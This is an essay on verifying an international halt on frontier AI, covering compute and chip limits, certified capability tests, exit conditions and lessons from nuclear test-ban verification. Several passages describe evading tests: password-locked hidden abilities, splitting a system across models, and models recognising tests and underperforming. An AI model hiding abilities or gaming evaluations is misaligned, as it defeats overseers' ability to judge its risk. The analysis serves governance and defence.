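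Inspectors could also limit the connections between chips. Chips that train a model together exchange huge amounts of data, while chips that answer users' questions send out little more than text. A group of 128 chips with fast links to each other and a slow link to the outside could still serve users but could not efficiently join a large training run. Scher and Thiergart think this would take only minor changes to existing technology. Inspectors would need physical access to the chips but not to the operator's code.

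None of these checks depends on what a model can do. A training run of 10²⁵ operations is a breach even if the resulting model is useless.

### Checking a ban on research

A ban on research is much harder to check, because research needs less equipment. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study which found that researchers developed about half of the technical innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. A small group could therefore make similar discoveries with the sixteen chips that the MIRI draft would leave unmonitored. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so the group would eventually need a bigger cluster to find out which of its ideas were useful.

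Inspectors would therefore have to monitor people as well as machines. Scher estimates that there are tens of thousands of relevant researchers. He lists 28 ways to check on them and considers whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work the most effective against secret projects. Governments could pay informants, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) does. The SEC gives them 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

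If a company had declared itself to inspectors, an AI system could read all its code and refer only suspected breaches to a person, which would protect most trade secrets. Inspectors could also review the code for every training run on a monitored cluster and look for unfamiliar methods. A secret group might still discover a better method, but using it on the largest clusters would risk exposure.

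Some of the proposed checks are very intrusive. A companion version of the treaty, in *Article IX* from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, suggests placing auditors inside high-risk organisations and monitoring the jobs and whereabouts of people who used to do the banned research. Scher warns that governments could misuse such powers for political repression.

Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem. Today a secret project needs both chips and scarce experts, and an expert may reveal it. If AI systems learn to do the research, the project will need only the chips.

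### How rival states could certify a test

Governments would have to test existing models to find out what they can do, and rivals would need a way to do this without revealing secrets. Suppose the United States wants to know whether a Chinese model can help design a pathogen. China won't hand over the model's weights, because the Americans could copy the model, and the Americans won't share their test questions, because China could train the model on them and might learn something about weapons.

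Harack and colleagues describe how the two governments could run the test anyway. In this example, it would work roughly as follows:

1. The governments agree on a rule and on a program that will test whether the model complies. Both read the program's code. It has places for two secret inputs, the Chinese model and the American questions.
2. When China trains the model, approved hardware in its data centre calculates a "commitment", a short string of characters derived from the model's files. Nobody can work out the model from the string, but any change to the files would produce a different string. Both governments keep a copy.
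3. China and the United States send their secret inputs, in encrypted form, to a data centre in a neutral country. Both governments have inspected this data centre and continue to monitor it.
4. The program runs inside a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a chip that hides data even from the machine's owner. The chip signs a statement identifying the code, so both governments can confirm that it is the program they agreed on.
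5. The program calculates the commitment again from the files China has sent. If the two strings differ, China has submitted a different model.
6. The program asks the questions, marks the answers and reports only whether the model complies with the rule. The machine then erases both secrets.

Step 5 matters because the easiest way to cheat would be to submit a weaker model. The commitment from step 2 ties the test to the model that China trained. To show that it also uses that model, China would need the chips running it to produce the same string. China could also let the neutral data centre repeat parts of the training to prove that the model came from the declared data and methods.

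Phones already use trusted execution environments to check their owners' fingerprints or faces, according to *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026). Nvidia's H100 chip has one too. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* concludes that such environments on AI chips still need research and development before governments can rely on them, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could resist a well-resourced state. A chip's power consumption can also leak data if someone measures it 1,000 times a second.

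Another approach would put less trust in the AI chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a "Secure Gateway Device" that would tap a cluster's network and process the traffic so that both sides could verify it later. The design is still schematic. In theory, governments could also use zero-knowledge proofs, which show mathematically that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. Harack and colleagues consider them impractical at this scale for now because they take an enormous amount of computing.

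The procedure also limits what governments can test. Software has to do all the scoring, and the model can't use the internet because it could send secrets out. Testers could still give an agent a simulated network to attack inside the data centre, but they couldn't run a human uplift study there.

Human assessors could handle cases that software can't judge, but nobody can erase their memories afterwards. Harack and colleagues suggest barring assessors from working for any government or leading AI company for some years. In extreme cases, they might have to live and work at an isolated site. They could report each verdict with a signal as simple as a flag that both governments could see from outside the building.

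At best, the procedure would prove that the agreed test ran on the right model and produced the reported result, but it would not improve a poor test. MIRI thinks testers might catch up with AI's abilities if an agreement slowed progress. Tests would also stay useful for longer under a halt, because models would take longer to master them.

### Ways to cheat on a certified test

A government could train its model to hide a banned ability until someone enters a password. A password of twelve random letters has almost 10¹⁷ possibilities, so testers could not guess it. They might try to bring out the ability with further training, but Harack and colleagues warn that this could fail if the model showed no trace of it. Even skilled people with full access to the model might miss the ability.

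One possible defence is to run a series of small experiments with the same training method on familiar data, then use the results to estimate how capable a large model should be. If the estimate was 70% and the submitted model scored 40%, inspectors would have good reason to investigate. Harack and colleagues also suggest keeping every model smaller than the smallest one that could be a serious threat. This may be the best protection against a rigged capability test, because a size limit does not depend on the test.

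A government could also split a dangerous system into several models that could each pass the test on their own. One might plan laboratory work, another might write the instructions, and a third might check them for mistakes. Harack and colleagues don't know which set of tests would catch this. They suggest requiring developers to declare how their models exchange data and which models control others, but inspectors would then have to check the declarations.

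Distillation, which trains one model on another's output, is hard to detect because the training code and computing use may look normal. To prove where the data came from, inspectors might have to track all output from every large model, which Harack and colleagues consider probably infeasible. They think it may be more practical to assume that developers will use distillation and set the limits accordingly.

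The state that writes the test can cheat as well. American testers could hide a few pictures among their questions to find out whether a Chinese military model recognises a certain camouflage pattern, which could reveal a weakness in China's forces. Reporting only a yes or no limits how much each test reveals, but testers can combine the answers, and twenty well-chosen yes-or-no questions can distinguish more than a million possibilities.

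China would therefore want to check the test before allowing it to run, and the United States would want to know what China was checking for. Harack and colleagues call this the "Who watches the watchers?" problem and do not claim to solve it. They suggest that experts from neutral states could inspect the secret questions. The two governments could also commit to their questions before learning how the other side would check them, so a dishonest tester would risk exposure. Either government could refuse a test it distrusted, but if it refused a clearly harmless one, others might conclude that it was hiding something.

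### When the methods could be ready

Harack and colleagues judge that rules for data-centre computation cannot be verified today but probably could be after five years of serious effort. Their judgement covers limits on how developers train and run models, so it applies to much of what verifiers would have to check under a halt.

Harack and colleagues based this verdict on deliberately pessimistic assumptions: that developers could train large models across many small sites, that training methods might improve quickly, that armies and intelligence agencies would use AI for secret work, and that a treaty might have to cover that work. But the five years begin only once governments start making a serious effort. Much also depends on the neutral data centre. Work on one could start now, but nobody has publicly shown how to secure it against a capable state.

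Scher and Thiergart seem more optimistic. They think states could probably verify many AI agreements even if they had to do so very soon, although most of the methods they describe still need years of development. They rely more on access, and inspectors who can walk around a data centre and read its records have less need for chips with a verifiable record of their use. Harack and colleagues want methods that would also protect military secrets, which is much harder.

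Two governments that accepted intrusive inspections could therefore start a halt before the more advanced technology was ready. They could not certify capability tests as quickly, because neither would let the other's inspectors see its model's weights. The five-year estimate covers only the ability to check that a computation followed a rule, not whether a reliable test for dangerous abilities will exist by then.

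### Decisions that would depend on tests

The agency that ran a halt could decide when to revise the limits by giving each year's new models the same tests as older ones and comparing the results. If a model trained with 10²³ operations in 2030 performed as well as one that had needed 10²⁴ in 2026, training would have become ten times as efficient, and the agency would have good reason to cut the limit to a tenth. Old tests would be good enough for this comparison, provided nobody had trained the newer model on the questions. But the agency would learn only about methods developers had used on declared clusters.

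Exemptions would need closer attention. Suppose a company wanted to train a large medical model. Before training, inspectors could examine the planned data, code and amount of computing, then issue a licence that unlocked the chips. During training, they could test unfinished versions and stop the run if a dangerous ability appeared. Harack and colleagues point out that these tests would have to be quick, cheap and automatic. The company would have a better chance of stealing secret test questions if they were on the same machines as the model. Inspectors could test the model much more thoroughly after training, but by then it would already exist. A careful agency would probably check at all three stages.

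Testers could also help decide which existing models people may run. One of Scher's 28 mechanisms would restrict chips to running models that can't do banned research. Because testers can't yet establish an upper limit on a model's abilities, he leans towards a list of approved models rather than a list of banned ones, which would leave any untested model legal.

A test could provide the first clue that a halt had been breached. If the halt restricted both computing and research, models should improve very little, so a company whose new model was much better than its last would have to explain why. Scher thinks such a result could justify further investigation but could not prove a breach, because researchers can't reliably predict how capable a model will be from what went into it. The improvement might also come from better prompting. A government could avoid producing a suspicious result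 by keeping its best model secret.

### Deciding when to end the halt

Most proposals for limiting AI development assume that the limits will eventually end, but few explain how. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, compares conditions governments could set for relaxing the limits. He imagines an agreement between China and the members of NATO that caps training computation and raises the cap in steps. None of the earlier treaties he examined specifies conditions for ending the whole treaty.

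Finke rates each condition on four criteria, which he ranks in this order of importance: accuracy (whether the condition reflects the real level of risk), sovereignty (whether governments keep control over their own decisions), verifiability (whether everyone can tell if the world has met the condition) and precedent (whether similar conditions have worked in other treaties).

| Condition for relaxing the limits | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
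|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition at all | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions that the parties specify later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

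A fixed time limit on the halt is easy to check but has little to do with safety, and companies could spend the time preparing to race once it ended. A period without incidents is weak evidence of safety, because systems that are safe under the limits may not stay safe without them. Someone who wanted the halt to continue could also deliberately cause an incident.

Only progress in preparedness gets a high rating for accuracy. Finke uses "preparedness" to mean both safety research and society's ability to cope with effects such as cyberattacks and mass unemployment. The MIRI draft's conditions for ending its halt include strong controls on misuse and an established consensus that alignment methods work. Governments could ask a council of experts to decide whether the world had met such conditions, but they might not accept the answer, especially if they worried more than the experts did about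 unemployment or less about rogue AI.

A more specific condition might require a capable model that testers could not trick into giving harmful answers. In an experiment Finke describes, testers spent 3,000 hours attacking a system without finding a method that worked on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people found one within five days.

If 3,000 independent attacks on a model all failed, the true success rate could still plausibly be as high as 0.1%, which would mean about a thousand successes in a million attacks. Meeting the condition would also provide little evidence about whether a model hides its aims. Finke suggests addressing that risk by requiring a capable model whose outputs researchers can fully explain from its internal workings. This would be much stronger evidence than good behaviour, but researchers have not agreed on exactly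 what to require.

Finke recommends leaving the conditions for relaxing the limits to a new organisation, which would work them out during a five-year agreement. The conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society, and the member states would have to accept them. If the members could not agree after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

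A member could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. Finke chose four months because the fastest construction of a leading data centre so far took about that long. The other members would then have time to respond if a country outside the agreement started to catch up. He would leave the withdrawal clause out if no outside country had a realistic chance of catching up.

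This plan is weak if the members disagree. If an extension needs everyone's consent, a government that wants to resume development can reject every proposed condition, refuse the extension and wait for the agreement to expire. The burden of proof would then fall on those who want to keep the limits, whereas the MIRI draft puts it on those who want to exceed them. Governments could reverse this by keeping the limits in place until they agreed on conditions. But Finke thinks governments are more likely to break an agreement they can't leave, and he assumes they have no technical means of stopping each other.

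Finke also considers banning dangerous abilities directly, such as a model's ability to copy itself without help. Such a ban would need no exit condition, because it would apply only to dangerous models. But it would depend entirely on capability tests, and nobody has yet defined levels of ability in a way that developers could not get round. He therefore prefers limits that are easier to check, combined with conditions for relaxing them.

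Harack and colleagues think verification needs five years of serious effort, which is the length of his term. If governments started only when they signed the agreement, they might be able to verify rules on data-centre computation just as the first term ended. By then, the new organisation would have had to write its conditions with almost no experience of certified tests. If governments started three years before signing, it could have about three years of experience to draw on.

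## What arms control shows about preparing verification early

States have at least once prepared to verify a treaty before agreeing to it. In 1958, scientists first met to work out how to check a ban on nuclear tests, and governments agreed on a complete ban in 1996. Detection methods, negotiations and politics changed at different times in those 38 years, so researchers can ask how much the methods mattered.

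### The talks of 1958 to 1963

Nuclear tests in the open air spread radioactive fallout, and by the mid-1950s many people wanted to stop them. Scoville's *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban* recounts how experts from East and West met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958 to discuss how to detect violations of a ban. They agreed that tests in the air and the oceans were easy to detect. Underground tests were much harder to detect, because a well-contained explosion could be detected at a distance only by its seismic waves, which resemble those of an earthquake. The experts had data from just one such test, an American explosion of 1.7 kilotons (equivalent to 1,700 tons of TNT).

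*Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) describes the network the experts recommended, which would have had 160 to 170 land stations and ten ships. It was expected to identify 90% of underground events of five kilotons or more. Inspectors would have had to visit the sites of the rest, which the Soviet side estimated at 20 a year and the American side at 100.

This agreement lasted less than five months. In January 1959 American negotiators told the Soviets that data from new tests indicated the network would be reliable only above about 20 kilotons. American scientists considered these data much better than those from the first test, according to the US State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group*. Then Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, calculated that a country could muffle an explosion, perhaps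 by a factor of 300, by setting it off in a huge underground cavity. The Soviets asked why a country that wanted a treaty was spending money on ways to break it.

The United States and the Soviet Union never agreed on how many inspections a nuclear test ban should allow. In 1961 the United States wanted twenty a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviet Union offered three. By the end of 1962 President Kennedy was asking for eight to ten, and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was offering two or three. By early 1963 the United States wanted seven and the Soviet Union offered three, according to Daley's *Proving the Negative* (War on the Rocks, 2026). That August the two countries and Britain signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground.

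The 1963 test ban treaty seems to support only in part the idea that states ban what they can check. It had no verification provisions, because each side assumed it could detect breaches from outside the other's territory. But it also banned tests in space, which an American panel had found would be difficult to detect. The difficulty of detection was a real obstacle to a complete ban, but it was also a convenient argument for people who wanted to keep testing. The American military chiefs made a large programme of underground tests a condition of their support, and Congress would apparently have rejected a complete ban even if the two leaders had agreed on a number of inspections.

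### What the advisers got wrong

In 1959 Carl Romney, a US Air Force seismologist, told Congress that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from five-kiloton explosions. By the early 1970s seismologists knew that the true figure was about zero. One reason was that an earthquake produces much stronger surface waves than an explosion whose other waves are the same size. Researchers established this too late to affect the talks. By the late 1960s, monitoring was as good as the United States had wanted in 1963, although nobody had built the Geneva network. Richards and Zavales estimate that the network would have been about ten times better than the Americans required.

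The negotiators also nearly agreed on a limit that neither side understood. In February 1960 the United States proposed banning underground tests above seismic magnitude 4.75. The Soviet Union accepted the figure a month later, on condition that both sides also suspended smaller tests. To convert magnitude (m) into explosive yield in kilotons (Y), American experts used roughly this formula:

m = 3.9 + (2/3) log₁₀ Y

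A magnitude of 4.75 then corresponds to about 19 kilotons. Later measurements at the Nevada test site gave m = 3.92 + 0.81 log₁₀ Y, which makes 4.75 about 10 kilotons. For the main Soviet site they gave m = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ Y, which makes it about 2.5 kilotons. A limit of 4.75 would therefore have let the Americans test bombs about four times as powerful as the Soviets could. A cap on training computation has a similar weakness, because two countries with different training methods could get models of very different ability from the same number of operations.

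Seismologists improved their methods largely by monitoring real tests. In the three decades after the 1963 talks, six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground explosions, about one a week. These tests, which a complete ban would have prevented, produced most of the data that made such a ban easy to verify.

### Twenty years of trials

After another meeting of experts in 1973, two Swedish researchers concluded that occasional meetings would never produce a working system. On 22 July 1976, the disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Ad Hoc Group of Scientific Experts, with members from both sides of the Cold War. The group worked under a series of mandates and last met in August 1996. *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025), an account by one of the group's members, describes three large trials.

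| Trial | What the group tried out |
|---|---|
| 1984 | Exchanging short summaries of seismic signals, mostly over the links that weather services used |
| 1991 | Exchanging full recordings as well, with data centres in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Arlington, Virginia |
| 1995–2000 | A prototype of a single international data centre, with more than 50 countries taking part and plans for 151 seismic stations |

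Formal negotiations on a complete ban began in January 1994, and in September 1996 the United Nations adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans nuclear explosions of any size. The National Academies' *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997) explains that the text runs to 90 pages, about 50 times the length of the 1963 treaty, largely because of its verification provisions. The planned network combines seismic stations with stations that detect sound in the oceans, very low-frequency sound in the air, and airborne radioactive material. Seismic monitoring was the most developed of these four methods in 1996, and Ringdal (1996) largely credits the Group of Scientific Experts for this.

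The timing of the treaty depended on politics rather than on the capacity to verify it. By the end of the 1960s, seismologists could have monitored the ban that the Americans wanted in 1963, but governments did not conclude a complete ban for more than 25 years after that. The politics had changed by the 1990s. Hall (2026), in *30 years later*, points to the arms reductions that Washington and Moscow had agreed, and to the 1995 decision to extend the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty indefinitely.

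The group's work probably mattered more once the talks had started. Negotiators finished in under three years, while China and France were announcing that they needed more tests. They could hardly have settled so much technical detail in that time if they had also had to invent the network. This supports preparing before a policy window opens, but the group worked for more than 17 years before negotiations began. A government that expected to use its investment within five years would have been disappointed.

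### A network without a treaty

The treaty is still not in force. It needs ratification by 44 named states, and nine of those are missing, including the United States, China and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023, according to AP's *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning* (2026). The signatories built the network anyway, through a preparatory organisation in Vienna, the CTBTO. The CTBTO's *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2025) gives these figures:

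| | Mid-2025 |
|---|---|
| Monitoring stations installed | 301 of 321 |
| Laboratories in the full network | 16 |
| Staff | 340 |
| Budget for 2025 | $139 million |
| Total budgets, 1997–2025 | $3.15 billion |
| Share of that total for installing and upgrading stations | About 18% |

The annual budget is about fourteen times that of the American centre that tests AI models. Most of the total went on running the system and the organisation, so founding a verification body commits governments to paying for it for decades.

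The network first faced a real case on 9 October 2006, when North Korea tested a nuclear device. More than 20 seismic stations recorded the explosion, and the signatory governments received an automatic analysis in less than two hours, according to the CTBTO's *2006 DPRK Announced Nuclear Test*. Analysts narrowed the location to an area of less than 1,000 square kilometres, small enough for an inspection under the treaty. Two weeks later, a station in Canada, 7,500 kilometres away, detected traces of radioactive xenon. The CTBTO's *Detecting Nuclear Weapon Test Explosions* notes that only 60% of the network was working at the time. Building that much of it had taken ten years, after twenty years of preparation.

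The CTBTO's monitoring network has detected all six of North Korea's declared nuclear tests, so verification capacity can be useful without a treaty in force. Detection did not stop North Korea from testing again, though. Kennedy and Khrushchev could not agree on on-site inspections, and the CTBTO still cannot carry one out until the treaty enters into force. In November 2026 about 250 experts from more than 60 countries were practising an inspection in Namibia, the head of the CTBTO told Chernenko in *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям*.

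States carried out more than 2,000 nuclear explosions before 1996 and fewer than a dozen since. The network did not cause this change, because Hall dates the American, Russian and British moratorium from 1992, before the network existed. But it may have helped the moratorium last by giving each state a way to check the others. Floyd (2026), the head of the CTBTO, writes in *Less testing was a choice. So is the future* that the network can detect an explosion of 500 tons. But the treaty also bans smaller explosions, and the network might miss a small enough test. The United States has raised concerns about Chinese and Russian activities since 2019, and at the end of 2025 President Trump accused both countries of testing, which an absence of signals could not disprove.

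### Missiles and biological weapons

Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres and to admit each other's inspectors. Harack and colleagues credit new ways of verifying missiles with widening the options for arms control towards the end of the Cold War and eventually making the treaty possible. But Soviet politics also changed in those years, and better techniques alone are unlikely to explain why a government that would accept at most three inspections a year in 1963 now accepted far more intrusive ones. Violations were also easier to identify because the treaty banned a whole class of missile, so finding even one after the deadline would have established a breach.

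States agreed to the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 without being able to verify compliance. The Soviet Union joined and secretly ran a large biological weapons programme, which Russia's president acknowledged in 1992. Governments later tried and failed to add a verification protocol, partly because of disputes over commercial secrets, research on defences against biological weapons, and export controls. Daley adds that the technology itself made those disputes harder to resolve. The same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, while a missile silo is large, fixed and visible from above.

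| Agreement | Did capacity come first? | Was it decisive? | What happened without it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited test ban, 1963 | Yes for air and sea, no for underground | Partly; it helped to determine what the treaty covered | More than 1,500 underground tests |
| Comprehensive test ban, 1996 | Yes, by more than 25 years | Not for the timing; probably for finishing so quickly | Disputes over very small tests continue |
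| INF Treaty, 1987 | Yes, on Harack and colleagues' account | It helped, along with a change in Soviet politics | Inspections ended in 2001; in 2019 the United States left, accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | No | No; states signed anyway | A secret Soviet programme |

Capacity was therefore neither necessary for a treaty nor enough to bring one about. It most clearly affected what a treaty could cover and how far its members could rely on it. States would need to be able to rely on a halt in AI development, because a state that stopped while its rival secretly continued might lose a great deal.

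### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Rock carries the waves from an explosion in the same way whether or not a station is recording them. A government can try to muffle the explosion, but this is difficult. One American project planned a $3.2 million cavity for an explosion of only 100 tons, and by 1965 it had spent more than that without starting to dig. An AI model, by contrast, may recognise a test and underperform, and a developer could train it to hide an ability at much lower cost.

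Explosions are also easier to define than dangerous abilities. The test-ban treaty could prohibit every nuclear explosion, and experts can usually agree on whether one has happened unless it was very small. A model's ability to help make a pathogen is a matter of degree, and it depends on who is using the model, with what tools and for how long.

Seismologists could also study the Soviet Union without its permission, because seismic waves crossed its borders. Harack and colleagues point out that governments have no comparably reliable way to learn from outside what another country's computers are doing. Seismologists could also check their methods against many known cases, including thousands of earthquakes a year and the explosions. Nobody has a similar collection of AI models that are known to be dangerous and good at hiding it.

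Counting chips and measuring electricity use resemble test-ban verification more than testing models does. Large data centres are hard to hide, and inspection does not change the number of chips, whereas a model may behave differently when it is tested. The test-ban history therefore better supports preparing to verify limits on computing power than preparing to certify what models can do.

### Whether better monitoring makes agreement harder

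Daley argues that progress in monitoring can reduce the chance of an agreement. He imagines a deal in which the United States and China would each declare every training run above a set size and let the other monitor it. To check the declarations, monitors might need records of how many chips each data centre has, how they are connected and how heavily they are used. These records could also reveal how fast a company runs its experiments or which sites do secret government work. Better analysis, including by AI, would extract more secrets from the same records, and governments would have to assume that a rival would store them and analyse them again with future systems.

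On this account, each government would respond by sharing less, which would leave more doubt about compliance. Opponents of the deal would cite that doubt and demand stronger checks, which would expose more secrets. Daley describes this as a loop that technical progress could speed up.

The talks of 1958 to 1963 support part of his argument. The Soviets rejected most inspections as espionage, and opponents of a ban used the theory that explosions could be muffled to claim that no monitoring network would be good enough. New data in 1959 made the Americans less willing to sign, even though their monitoring was improving.

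Later in the same talks, however, better monitoring reduced the demand for inspections. By 1962 American researchers had cut their estimate of the number of shallow Soviet earthquakes above magnitude 4.75 from 100 a year to about 40, and expected only 10 to 15 events of that size to remain unidentified. The United States lowered its demand from twenty inspections to between eight and ten, and by Daley's figures to seven. This shrank the gap between the two sides from seventeen inspections to four, though the Soviet offer hardly changed. Politics prevented the two governments from closing the remaining gap.

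The present network is further evidence against Daley's claim as a general rule. Russia hosts 32 of the network's 337 facilities and sends their data to Vienna, where all the signatories can use them. Russia finished the last of its facilities in December 2023, shortly after withdrawing its ratification. Governments seem willing to accept even very sensitive instruments if the data reveal little beyond what the treaty bans. A seismic station records earthquakes and explosions, but a log of chip use could reveal much more, so Daley's warning is most persuasive for monitoring inside data centres.

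Daley's main remedy is to separate the evidence of compliance from everything else, and to let the monitored side check what the monitors collect, keep and pass on. The proposed neutral data centre, which would report only whether a model complied with a rule, follows the same principle. Daley accepts that nobody knows whether this separation would hold against a determined state.

He also wants experts from both sides to test monitoring methods, and ways of defeating them, before governments commit themselves to treaty positions. He cites the Group of Scientific Experts as evidence that shared technical work can come before political agreement, but thinks AI requires much shorter cycles than the group's two decades. Testing early matters because the Americans raised the possibility of muffled explosions in the middle of negotiations, when the Soviets could easily take it for an excuse. American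 and Chinese researchers could study how a state might disguise a training run now, while neither government has a draft treaty to defend or attack.
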